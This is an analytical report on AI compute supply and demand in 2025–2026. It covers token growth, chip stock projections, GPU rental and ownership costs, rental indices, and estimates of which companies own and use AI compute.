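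The shortage and the apparent slack are compatible. Emberson and Sevilla assign every Blackwell chip to answering requests, but developers also use many chips for training and research. The model they use, Kimi K2.6, is also smaller than the leading closed models. GPT-5.5 sells for 7.5 times Kimi K2.6's price, and if half of that is profit, as they guess, it costs 3.75 times as much to run. Operators also have to meet peak traffic, not just average traffic. If half the chips did training and peak traffic were twice the average, the three adjustments together would cut capacity 15-fold. A 30-fold margin would then shrink to about twofold, and would be smaller still after allowing for chips held by companies that have no shortage. Counting older Nvidia chips and other makers' chips, which provide about 60% of the world's processing speed, would raise the margin.

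Capacity therefore runs short for some companies and models well before it does for the world as a whole. Emberson and Sevilla expect scarce capacity to go to the most productive uses, such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper models, which may match today's best ones fairly soon.

### Token growth since the estimate

Google's later figures do not support growth of 10x a year. The most regularly updated series counts tokens that customers buy directly through the API. Google's *Alphabet earnings Q3 2025* (2025) reported 7 billion tokens a minute. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) reported more than 16 billion, up from 10 billion the quarter before. The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race* gives 22 billion for the second quarter.

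| Quarter | Tokens per minute | Growth in the quarter | Same pace for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 7 billion | | |
| Q4 2025 | 10 billion | 1.4x | 4.2x |
| Q1 2026 | 16 billion | 1.6x | 6.6x |
| Q2 2026 | 22 billion | 1.4x | 3.6x |

Over the three quarters together, the rate is 4.6x a year. Google's total across all products grew at a similar rate, about 4.7x a year, from 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in autumn 2025 (The Decoder, *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*) to over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026 (PC Gamer, *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*). Growth had been faster in the spring of 2025, when the monthly total more than doubled between May and June.

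The Decoder argues that such token totals mostly measure computing effort and are a poor guide to how much people use AI or what they get from it. This is a good objection to using the totals as a sign of popularity, but it matters much less for a forecast of compute, which has to estimate that effort. The totals measure effort only roughly, though, because a token from a small model takes far less computing than one from a large model.

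Token use on OpenAI's API grew faster, from about 6 billion to 15 billion tokens a minute in some five months, or 9x a year, according to Ojha's personal newsletter, *The Compute Crunch*. For the market as a whole, growth of 5x to 10x a year looks reasonable. With capacity for agents growing 4.6x, the shortage would barely worsen at the lower end of that range.

The slower growth figures are hard to interpret because a company can't serve more tokens than its chips allow, so once demand exceeds capacity, its traffic grows only as fast as its capacity. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, called the company "supply constrained" in July 2026, and The Next Web observes that he presented this as a sign of momentum. If he is right, Google's 3.6x figure for the latest quarter is a lower bound on growth in demand, whereas if Google had chips to spare, it is the growth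 in demand itself. Companies have an obvious reason to say they are supply constrained, but customers elsewhere were running into the same limits.

### Reasons why demand could slow

The simplest reason demand for tokens could fall is weak returns. An engineer who uses $300 of tokens a day costs an employer an extra $75,000 over a working year, and the employer will keep paying only if the added output is worth more. Companies may also decide that most of their experiments were not worth the money. Spending would fall before token use did, because customers can first move the same work to cheaper models.

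Adoption could also be slow or reach a ceiling. Among software engineers, going from 47% daily use to universal daily use would multiply demand by 2.1, and going from Meta's average use to Apple's limit would multiply it by another 25. Together these allow about 50-fold growth, which would take 1.7 years at 10x a year. Keeping up that pace for longer would require other occupations to use AI as heavily as programmers do, and they may lack work that an agent can do unattended and check for itself.

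Financing affects both supply and demand. If lenders became wary, cloud companies would order fewer chips, which would reduce supply and worsen any token shortage. But part of today's demand comes from AI developers whose investors cover their losses. If those investors withdrew, developers would have to cut their training and research, and the chips they gave up could serve customers' requests. A financial shock could therefore make tokens scarcer or more plentiful, depending on whether it reached the cloud companies or the developers first.

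### Revenue and adoption

Revenue in 2026 shows little sign of a slowdown. Alphabet said that Google Cloud grew 63% in the first quarter from a year earlier, to more than $20 billion. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported 82% for the second quarter, and Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports 103% for the third, when revenue reached $30.7 billion. Accelerating growth is unusual at this size. Customers' signed but unused orders also nearly doubled in the first quarter, to over $460 billion. The evidence is a little weaker because cloud revenue includes ordinary computing as well as AI. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that it now also includes sales of Google's own TPU systems, which another company may run or may leave idle until it has power.

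AI developers' revenue is also growing fast, but more slowly than before. According to a February 2026 estimate on Epoch AI's *Yafah Edelman* page, Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing 10x a year since it reached $1 billion, but 7x a year since July 2025. OpenAI's was growing 3.4x a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing 4x a year against OpenAI's 3x. These rates are well below 10x, though spending grows more slowly than token use when tokens get cheaper.

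Evidence on business adoption comes mostly from sellers. Paid monthly users of Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for companies, grew 40% in the first quarter, a pace that would multiply them by 3.8 over a year. Nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers each ran more than a trillion tokens in the year to mid-2026, according to The Next Web. Those customers are a small share of all businesses, so the figures are consistent with adoption having a long way to go or with heavy use remaining limited to a small group. Neither figure shows whether the customers earn back what they spend.

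Use has risen much faster among specialists. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, although some of the increase may come from authors who already used AI and have only now begun to acknowledge it. It also found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, since it means 4,000-fold growth in a year, and these researchers probably don't pay for their own tokens. Still, use shows no sign of levelling off among the people with the easiest access to agents, which is evidence against an early ceiling on use per person.

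The strongest evidence for a slowdown is financial. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was negative for the second quarter in a row, at minus $9.1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable. The company issued $28.7 billion of debt and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. Its share price fell about 11% after the results, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. An $8.7 billion loss on its investments in other companies also hurt its profits, so AI spending was only part of what investors disliked.

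Alphabet's accounts also show how returns could look weak while revenue grows. Its capital spending for 2026 could reach $205 billion, which is $41 billion a year when spread over five years. Google Cloud's operating profit tripled in a year to $11.1 billion in the third quarter, or $44 billion at an annual rate, only slightly more than that new annual cost. The cloud business does not have to cover all of the cost, because part of the investment serves Search and buildings last longer than five years. But it does have to keep growing quickly for this level of spending to pay off, and a year of slower but still good growth could lead investors to ask for cuts.

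On balance, the evidence up to November suggests that use will keep growing fast, though probably by less than 10x a year. If growth slows more sharply, the most likely cause is finance. Chip orders also suggest fast growth. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose about 65% in one quarter, to roughly 800,000 chips, according to Epoch AI. The possible slowdown in global compute sales is hard to interpret because Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its Rubin chips by July, according to Epoch AI.

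### Why capacity keeps growing when orders stop rising

Chip sales add to the existing stock, so capacity keeps growing even when sales stop growing. If makers had sold 13 million H100e in 2026, as they did in 2025, the stock would have grown by about two thirds, from 20 million to 33 million. Another year of the same sales would have added 39%, and a third year 28%.

In fact sales seem to have kept growing in 2026. At 2.5x growth, a slowdown would start from sales of 33 million H100e a year and a stock of 53 million:

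| Orders from 2027 onwards | Stock, end of 2027 | Stock, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| H100e sold keep growing 2.5x a year | 136 million | 342 million |
| Spending stays flat, chips get 1.3x cheaper per H100e each year | 96 million | 152 million |
| H100e sold stay at 33 million a year | 86 million | 119 million |
| H100e sold halve to 16.5 million and stay there | 70 million | 86 million |

Even if sales halve, the stock grows by nearly a third in 2027. These figures exclude retirements, which would remove a few million H100e by the end of 2028. The stock stops growing once owners scrap as many chips as they buy. If chips last five years and sales stay at 33 million a year, the stock would eventually level off at about 165 million, three times its present size.

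Deliveries would also be slow to respond to a fall in demand. Krohn gives waiting times of 36 to 52 weeks for Nvidia's data-centre chips, so buyers who stopped raising their orders in January 2027 would spend most of that year receiving the larger shipments they had ordered in 2026. Installation adds a few months, so a fall in demand could take well over a year to show in running capacity, whereas it would show in tokens served and revenue within weeks.

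Spare capacity could therefore appear even while use is still rising fast. In the past year, capacity for agents grew 1.8 times as much as processing speed did. If that gap persists and sales stay at 33 million H100e, capacity for agents would grow about 2.9x in 2027. If the chips were full at the start of that year and demand then doubled, about 30% of the capacity would be idle by the end. In a slowdown like the one in the IEA's Headwinds case, previously unmet requests would at first use the spare capacity, and limits on customers would loosen. Developers would probably use some of the remaining chips for research, and owners would switch off their oldest ones, which use the most power per token.

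## What moves the price of compute

Prices respond to a shortage or a glut well before the installed stock does. But "the price of compute" can mean four different things:

- the purchase price of a chip;
- the rent for an hour on a chip;
- the price of a token from the newest model;
- the price of a token of fixed quality, meaning the lowest price at which any model of a given ability, such as GPT-4's, is on sale.

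### How the four prices come apart

Rents and token prices are linked by the speed at which a chip writes:

*chip cost of a million tokens = rent per chip-hour ÷ millions of tokens written per hour*

In Epoch AI's calibrated model, a Blackwell rack with 8,000-token prompts generates about 20 million tokens an hour for each of its 72 chips. A B200 rented for $6.75 an hour in early September 2026 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*), so a million tokens took about 34 cents of chip time. Suppose the rent rises 30% and better software triples the output, while the chip's purchase price stays the same. Tokens of the same quality then cost 15 cents per million, less than half as much. If the newest model needs four times as much computing per token, its tokens cost nearly 60 cents per million.

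Rents rose in 2026, while cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic pushed token prices down (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). Phillips concludes that AI companies are losing more and more money on what they sell. The two prices alone don't show this, because a chip that writes three times as many tokens can earn more even if each token sells for half as much. But a price war, unlike a gain in efficiency, does reduce margins, and Phillips also reports that customers' spending on AI has slowed sharply.

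### What an hour costs the owner

An owner has to recover the purchase price of a chip, with interest, over its working life, much as a household repays a mortgage. The annuity rate is the share of the price that the owner must recover each year:

*annuity rate = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))*

Here *r* is the interest rate and *n* is the chip's life in years. The hourly cost is then

*cost per hour = capital cost × annuity rate ÷ hours in use per year + power and operation*

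Take an H100e that costs $25,000, with 10% interest and 70% use, or 6,132 hours a year. Over five years the annuity rate is 26.4%, so the owner needs $6,595 a year, or $1.08 for each hour of use, before power. Over three years the rate is 40.2%, and the cost rises to $1.64. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Capital cost | Life | Interest | Hours in use | Cost per hour before power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
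| $25,000 | 5 years | 10% | 70% | $1.08 |
| $25,000 | 3 years | 10% | 70% | $1.64 |
| $25,000 | 6 years | 10% | 70% | $0.94 |
| $25,000 | 5 years | 7% | 70% | $0.99 |
| $25,000 | 5 years | 15% | 70% | $1.22 |
| $25,000 | 5 years | 10% | 50% | $1.51 |
| $40,000 | 5 years | 10% | 70% | $1.72 |

*The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays 7% interest on 96% of its debt, because most of its signed customers have top credit ratings, but that buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15 to 16%. The higher rate adds more than 20 cents an hour to the cost of the same chip.

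Power matters much less. An H100 and its share of the building draw about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 11 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Staff, repairs and other operating costs might bring the total to 30 cents, a round figure used in the calculations below.

Nvidia charged roughly $25,000 for an H100 chip alone, but the capital cost of a complete system is higher because an owner also needs a server, a network and a building. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gave a median asking price, at the index's launch, of $324,438 for a new server with eight H100s, or $40,555 per chip. A server with eight B300s, a later Blackwell chip, cost 1.68 times as much. If a B300 is at least as fast as a B200, that is at most $27,000 per H100e, so a buyer who mainly wants speed has little reason to buy a new H100.

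### Costs and rents since 2023

In the AI Futures forecast, Dean projected that the total cost of ownership per H100e would fall from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027, or 26% a year, which matches the forecast's 1.35x annual gain in chip efficiency. The table below converts the cost of each year's chips into an hourly cost over five years, on the same assumptions as before. It compares these hourly costs with the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract, from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. SemiAnalysis publishes the range that holds the middle half of prices, and the table uses the midpoint.

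| Year | Dean's cost per H100e | Ownership cost per hour | One-year H100 rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $50,000 | $2.15 | $3.01 |
| 2024 | $40,000 | $1.72 | $2.36 |
| 2025 | $25,000 | $1.08 | $1.85 |
| 2026 | $20,000 | $0.86 | $2.35 (March) |
| 2027 | $15,000 | $0.65 | |

Until late 2025, rents fell about as fast as costs. The one-year rent for an H100 fell 21% a year, from about $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. The usual 30% annual gain in chips' cost-effectiveness lowers the cost of a given speed by 23% a year. The similarity makes sense because few customers will pay much more for an H100 than for the same speed on a newer chip when they can get one.

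SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. On-demand capacity of every type had sold out, and customers had already booked everything due to come online until August or September. Epoch AI estimated in May that hourly prices had risen about 30% in 2026, and thought the most likely cause was heavy buying by Anthropic and OpenAI.

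Higher costs also helped raise the price of compute. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, according to SemiAnalysis, and some operators postponed or abandoned new clusters as a result. Dean's figure of $20,000 for 2026 therefore looks too low. The IEA's estimate of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt implies $38,000 to $48,000 per H100e for a site full of B200s, or $1.60 to $2.00 an hour over five years. Adding 30 cents for power and operation brings the total close to the rent in March. The true cost is somewhat lower, because the IEA's figure includes buildings, which last longer than five years. Even so, rents in early 2026 were probably less than the nearly three times the cost of new capacity that the table suggests.

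Rents kept rising after the spring. By about October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory, so customers were paying for memory. A chip's H100e alone therefore poorly predicts what it will earn.

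### What the rental indices measure

Published H100 rents for 2026 range from about $2 to $3.50 an hour, partly because the indices measure different transactions:

| H100 rent | Inputs | Dollars per hour | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | Monthly survey of more than 100 market participants | 2.10–2.70 | April |
| SemiAnalysis, composite | Hourly prices from clouds and marketplaces, plus the survey | 2.80 | March |
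| Ornn, a compute trading platform | Completed rentals | 3.28 | 7 September |
| Smaller clouds | Completed rentals, weighted by volume | 2.74 | 16 October |
| Advertised rates | 36 listings from 34 providers | 3.53 | Mid-October |
| Western China | Monthly rents for whole servers | About 2.00 | 10 October |

The two mid-October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised prices were 29% higher than those in completed deals, although the two samples cover different sellers and periods. The Chinese figure, 14.32 yuan, comes from Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 prices in the Yangtze River Delta catch up*. Ornn describes its index as the first to use only completed transactions. *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports plans for futures that would settle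 against that index. CF Benchmarks instead collects on-demand prices automatically from cloud providers' systems. S&P Global Energy began daily assessments for four Nvidia chips in late 2026, in dollars per hour and in dollars per million output tokens. The per-token price depends on an assumption about how many tokens a chip produces, so it can change when rents don't.

Measured price changes depend on the index used. Between November 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis' one-year rent rose 36% while its composite stayed between $2.80 and $2.83. The composite gives hyperscalers the most weight, and on-demand sellers usually keep their prices fixed for months. When demand rises, the share of chips in use rises before the price does, so SemiAnalysis considers that share the better early indicator for on-demand rentals. SemiAnalysis sells this data and helps arrange rentals, so it has good information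 but also a commercial interest in the market.

Most compute rental by value takes place under privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer. AI developers dominate the four- and five-year deals, which often cover 50 MW or more. They have also been renewing their contracts for H100 and H200 clusters, so those chips never reach the open market. The remaining market is small and its prices swing widely, while the average rent changes slowly. If all contracts ran for three years and a third expired each year, a 38% rise in the price of new contracts would raise the average rent by only 13% in the first year.

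The prices of long contracts can also indicate how people expect rents to change. In October, a one-year lease on H100s in north-west China cost about 15% more than long contracts in the same region. If the long contracts run for five years, this gap is consistent with people expecting rents to fall by about 7% a year, much more slowly than the 21% a year before October 2025. Export controls make good chips scarce in China, so expectations may differ elsewhere.

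Token price indices have a different problem, which is that they don't hold model quality fixed. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* tracks a blended price across frontier and open models, which can change because sellers cut prices or because customers switch models. Ornn's newer index covers only frontier models, according to The Innermost Loop's *The First Frontier AI Token Price Index*, whose author has a financial interest in Ornn. The best evidence on the price of a fixed level of quality is still the 1,000-fold fall that Demirer and colleagues found on OpenRouter.

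### How long chips keep their value

Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected life when they report profits. A $25,000 chip costs $4,167 a year if it is expected to last six years and $8,333 a year if it is expected to last three. For a company with a million such chips, the choice changes annual profit by about $4.2 billion. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that the big technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming their chips would last too long.

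The hourly cost of $1.08 assumes that the chip earns the same rent for five years. If rent falls 21% a year, as it did up to October 2025, the chip has to earn about $1.56 an hour in the first year, because it will earn only 61 cents in the fifth. That starting rent is almost the same as a chip with a three-year life would need if rents held steady. Analysts who all assume a five-year life can therefore differ by nearly 50 cents an hour on what a chip needs to earn today, depending on how fast they expect rents to fall.

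The rents in the SemiAnalysis series allow a rough test of whether a chip's earning life of five or six years is reasonable. Suppose an operator bought an H100 at the start of 2024 and rented it out on one-year contracts 70% of the time, with running costs of 30 cents an hour. It would have earned about $12,600 in 2024, $9,500 in 2025 and, if the rent averages $2.35, $12,600 in 2026. Discounted at 10% a year, those earnings are worth about $28,800 at the time of purchase, enough to pay for the chip at $25,000 but not for a complete system at $40,000. The complete system would take just over five years to pay for itself if rents resumed their earlier fall in 2027. A life of five or six years looks reasonable so far, though without much margin, and it depends heavily on the shortage of 2026.

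An analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported by Asianet Newsable, found that rents for every chip it tracked were 9 to 143% higher than they would have been if they had declined in a straight line over six years. Even rents for the A100, a chip from 2020, had risen during 2026. But old chips hold their value most easily in a year of shortage, so this is weak evidence about what they would earn in a glut.

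A chip's economic life probably ends before it physically fails. An owner will keep it running as long as the rent exceeds the cost of power and operation, unless a better chip could use the same power. A chip shortage therefore keeps old chips in use longer. A power shortage shortens their lives, because an owner who can buy B200s but can't get more electricity has a reason to scrap H100s that are still profitable.

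### Rent when efficiency rises faster

At any moment the number of running chips is fixed, so the rent has to adjust until customers want exactly that many. With a price elasticity ε, the rent of an existing chip changes by a factor of

*(growth in demand at constant prices ÷ growth in capacity)^(1/ε)*

If ε is between 0.5 and 1, rent rises 30% when demand outgrows capacity by 14 to 30%. Small errors in forecasting demand or capacity can therefore produce large errors in the forecast rent.

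Faster efficiency gains lower the price of a fixed-quality token in almost every case, but their effect on chip rent depends on whether they come from hardware or software. Better chips add capacity that competes with older chips, which lowers the rent of an H100. Better software lets every chip produce more tokens per hour, so the rent can rise or fall depending on the elasticity of demand, meaning how much more customers buy as the price drops.

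The release of DeepSeek's models in early 2025 is a good test of whether more efficient software lowers rents, because cheap and capable models arrived suddenly. The one-year H100 rent was about $2.00 in the last quarter of 2024 and $1.95 in each of the next two quarters, a smaller decline than in most of 2024. If the efficiency shock lowered rents, growth in demand from other sources hid the effect. SemiAnalysis credits open models with strengthening rents later that year, since anyone can run them on rented chips.

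Better chips lower rents on older chips only once buyers can get the new ones in quantity. Before late 2025, forecasters generally expected H100 and H200 rents to drop considerably as Blackwell chips, which deliver much cheaper compute, became widespread. Instead, the rents held firm and then rose, because customers who could not get enough Blackwells took the older chips.

### Rent when demand slows

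Once an owner has paid for a chip, the purchase price no longer affects the decision to rent it out. Any rent above running cost is better than none, and an owner with loan payments to meet is especially unlikely to hold out for more. In a prolonged slump, the rent of an H100 could therefore fall towards 30 cents an hour, almost 90% below its March 2026 level, before owners switched the chip off.

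A milder slowdown would have a much smaller effect. In the earlier example, capacity for agents grows 2.9x in 2027 while demand doubles, leaving about 30% of the chips idle at constant prices. For customers to use all of them, the rent would have to fall 31% if the price elasticity of demand is 1, and 52% if it is 0.5.

Such a slowdown may have started in the autumn of 2026. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reports that AI spending has stalled, according to data from OpenRouter and Ramp, partly because customers did not use enough extra tokens to make up for lower prices. Some AI companies that had rented too many chips were reselling the surplus. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* reports that 59% of the participants at one event for trading chip contracts were sellers and 23% were buyers.

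Rents have fallen, by amounts that depend on who reports them:

- An executive at a company that runs models for customers told The Information that multi-year rents for some of the most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40% in a few weeks, according to NOWnews.
- The chief executive of Featherless AI, which also runs models for customers, had just signed leases of three to five years on Blackwell chips at up to 20% below October's average.
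- SemiAnalysis found a 10% fall in B300 and GB300 contracts in November, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*.
- Ornn's on-demand B200 rent fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

Individual buyers reported the largest falls, but they may have found sellers in unusual difficulty, so the 10% fall is probably closer to the typical change, and it is small compared with the rises earlier in the year. As late as 3 December, TechCrunch found that three index providers considered rents relatively stable, though their data come mostly from smaller clouds and miss much of what hyperscalers charge.

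Elon Musk's SpaceX, which rents out chips on a large scale, cut its Blackwell prices for smaller customers by 20 to 35%, from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. The new prices were still far above running cost. Around the same time, Anthropic reportedly decided not to renew a lease on 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was asking new tenants for about $5 an hour for those chips, compared with $6.53 in Ornn's completed deals. Musk says that only blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips are getting cheaper and that large, well-connected clusters cost more than before. He has an interest in saying so, but the distinction is plausible, since large training runs need many connected chips at once and a reseller's surplus rarely comes in that form.

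### Rent when hardware expands quickly

Rents fall when capacity grows faster than demand, as it did from 2023 to 2025. The installed stock tripled in 2025 alone, and the one-year H100 rent fell 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, even though use of AI was growing very fast. SemiAnalysis' composite, which puts more weight on large clouds' prices, fell further, from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in November 2025.

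In 2026 the stock of compute was on course to grow about 2.7x, nearly as fast as the year before, yet rents rose. Fast supply growth alone therefore does not predict the direction of rents. The effect of additional chips is predictable when demand is held constant. If additions had grown 3x in 2026 instead of 2.5x, the year-end stock would have been 13% larger and rents 12 to 22% lower, at elasticities between 1 and 0.5.

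A rush to expand can also raise prices before it lowers them. Operators order servers and memory a year or more before the new capacity comes online, and the orders raise hardware prices immediately. SemiAnalysis describes cloud companies seeing rents rise and buying more hardware before it gets more expensive, which tightens supply further. In an expansion limited by memory, the purchase price of a chip could rise for a year or two while rental income from chips already running also rose. Rents would fall only when the new fabs and data centres opened, which for the memory makers means around 2028.

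Falling rents eventually slow the growth of compute capacity. If a complete system costs $40,000 per H100e and 30 cents an hour to run, an operator who borrows at 7% needs a rent of about $1.90 an hour over five years to break even, and one who borrows at 15% needs about $2.25. At a rent of $2.00, only the first would keep ordering chips.

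## Who owns the capacity and who uses it

Companies that can borrow cheaply keep buying chips when rents fall, so the price of compute also affects who owns it. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models have driven much of the demand, owned almost none and rented what they used.

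### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Epoch AI starts from its estimates of how many chips of each model the makers have sold, then divides them among buyers. It credits the chips that Google and Amazon design entirely to those companies. Nvidia is harder, because it sells to many customers and does not publish what each one buys. The researchers combine four kinds of evidence:

- Nvidia tells investors roughly how much of its data centre revenue comes from its largest buyers. For most of 2025 it said that large cloud companies, which Epoch takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, accounted for about half.
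- Bloomberg analysts and the research firm Omdia have estimated individual companies' purchases. On average, their figures give Microsoft 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2024, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each.
- Capital spending provides a check. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's investment than the year before, in the middle of an AI building boom. Epoch therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%.
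- Hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies do. If they make up half the market, each dollar buys them 3 to 6% more chips than the average price implies.

Data centre records give a more direct count for two owners, xAI and CoreWeave. xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, merged into SpaceX in February 2026 and now operates as SpaceXAI. Its two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, held about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. CoreWeave has published both its chip count and its power. The chips it added in 2024 averaged 1,472 watts each, including the surrounding equipment. Epoch used that figure, and similar ones for newer chips, to estimate how many chips CoreWeave added in 2025 from the power it added. The result is about 850,000 H100e, including some chips still waiting for power. At typical rents, the chips already running would have brought in $4.9 billion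 in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

The hyperscalers' combined share is the most certain result, because Nvidia's statements constrain it. The split between them is less certain. Analysts paid little attention to Oracle until recently, so Epoch estimates its share of Nvidia's 2025 sales, 7 to 8%, mainly from its capital spending. Amazon's and Google's capital spending is a poor guide to their Nvidia purchases, since both also build data centres for their own chips and Amazon builds warehouses. For AMD, Epoch extends one firm's 2024 estimate that Meta bought half of the units sold of its main chip, and allows for a share of 30 to 60% in 2025.

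The ownership data are weakest for the roughly one quarter of Nvidia's compute that belongs to owners Epoch AI does not count separately. Epoch thinks neo-clouds are the most important of these owners. Some of the chips in this group probably went to China illegally. Epoch separately estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled there in 2024 and 2025, while Chinese customers have officially bought about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips since 2022.

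In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. An earlier Epoch AI summary had estimated the five hyperscalers' share of the world's compute at about two-thirds. Dividing the same holdings by the corrected total gives about 70%, so the correction probably explains most of the difference.

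Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world total. TPUs make up nearly 4 million of that, so the estimate of its lead depends more on Broadcom's accounts than on the uncertain split of Nvidia's sales. Epoch's 90% range for Google's fleet is 4.3 to 5.9 million, or roughly 21 to 29% of the total.

These figures loosely reflect who controls the capacity, not who legally owns it. Epoch AI attributes Colossus 2 to xAI although outside investors own part of it, and warns against using the data to value companies' assets.

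### Who uses the chips

In May 2026, Epoch AI tentatively estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. Its explorer of chip users, launched in September, gives median estimates for five developers. The last column shows each median as a share of the 16 million H100e that were running, assuming installation takes one quarter.

| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of running compute |
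|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

By these medians, OpenAI and Anthropic used 18%, and all five developers used 38%. If installation lagged by two quarters, the two companies' share would be 24%, above the range Epoch gave in May. Uncertainty about installation times therefore matters about as much as uncertainty about the companies.

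Epoch AI bases its estimate of Anthropic's capacity on a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI multiplies this by about 865 H100e per megawatt, which reflects a mix of Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips. Reported spending suggests a lower estimate, since Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo puts its power at about 74% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses cheaper chips, which could explain some of the gap.

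For DeepMind, Epoch first estimates that about 69% of Google's fleet was running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models take 35% of that half, through business customers, and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. These guesses strongly affect the estimate because advertising and recommendation systems also need many chips. The same uncertainty applies to Meta, where Epoch's estimate of the laboratory's share ranges from about a third to four-fifths.

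It is also debatable which chips count as a developer's own use. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls, and including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%. Epoch leaves them out but counts the equivalent chips for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for them. The explorer covers only American companies so far, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The remaining 60% or so of running compute therefore includes compute used by Chinese laboratories, hosts of open models, recommendation systems, and image, robotics and biology models.

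### Leases between AI companies

Renting can move compute from one developer to another without any new chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone holds about 280,000 H100e, equal to nearly a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

SpaceX's prospectus puts the number of chips leased to Anthropic at about 325,000, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. At $1.25 billion a month, that is $5.27 per chip-hour. If the chips in Colossus 2 are Blackwells, the price is about $3.30 per H100e-hour, well above the $2.35 per hour that a one-year H100 contract cost in March. Some of the difference may pay for the storage, networking and ordinary processors included in the lease, but Epoch AI also suspected that Anthropic was paying a large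 premium.

Explanations for the deal differ. SpaceX's prospectus describes it as a way to earn money from unused capacity. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) compares SpaceX to a property trust that earns its income from rent, and suggests three motives that probably all applied: improving the accounts before SpaceX's public share sale, a real shortage of compute, and SpaceX's skill at building data centres quickly.

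Google also rents compute, although it owns more AI compute than any other company. It agreed to rent about 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026. If these are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, while Epoch's rough estimate of the cost of Google's own TPUs is under $1. Google probably agreed to pay that much more because it could not get enough of its own chips in time.

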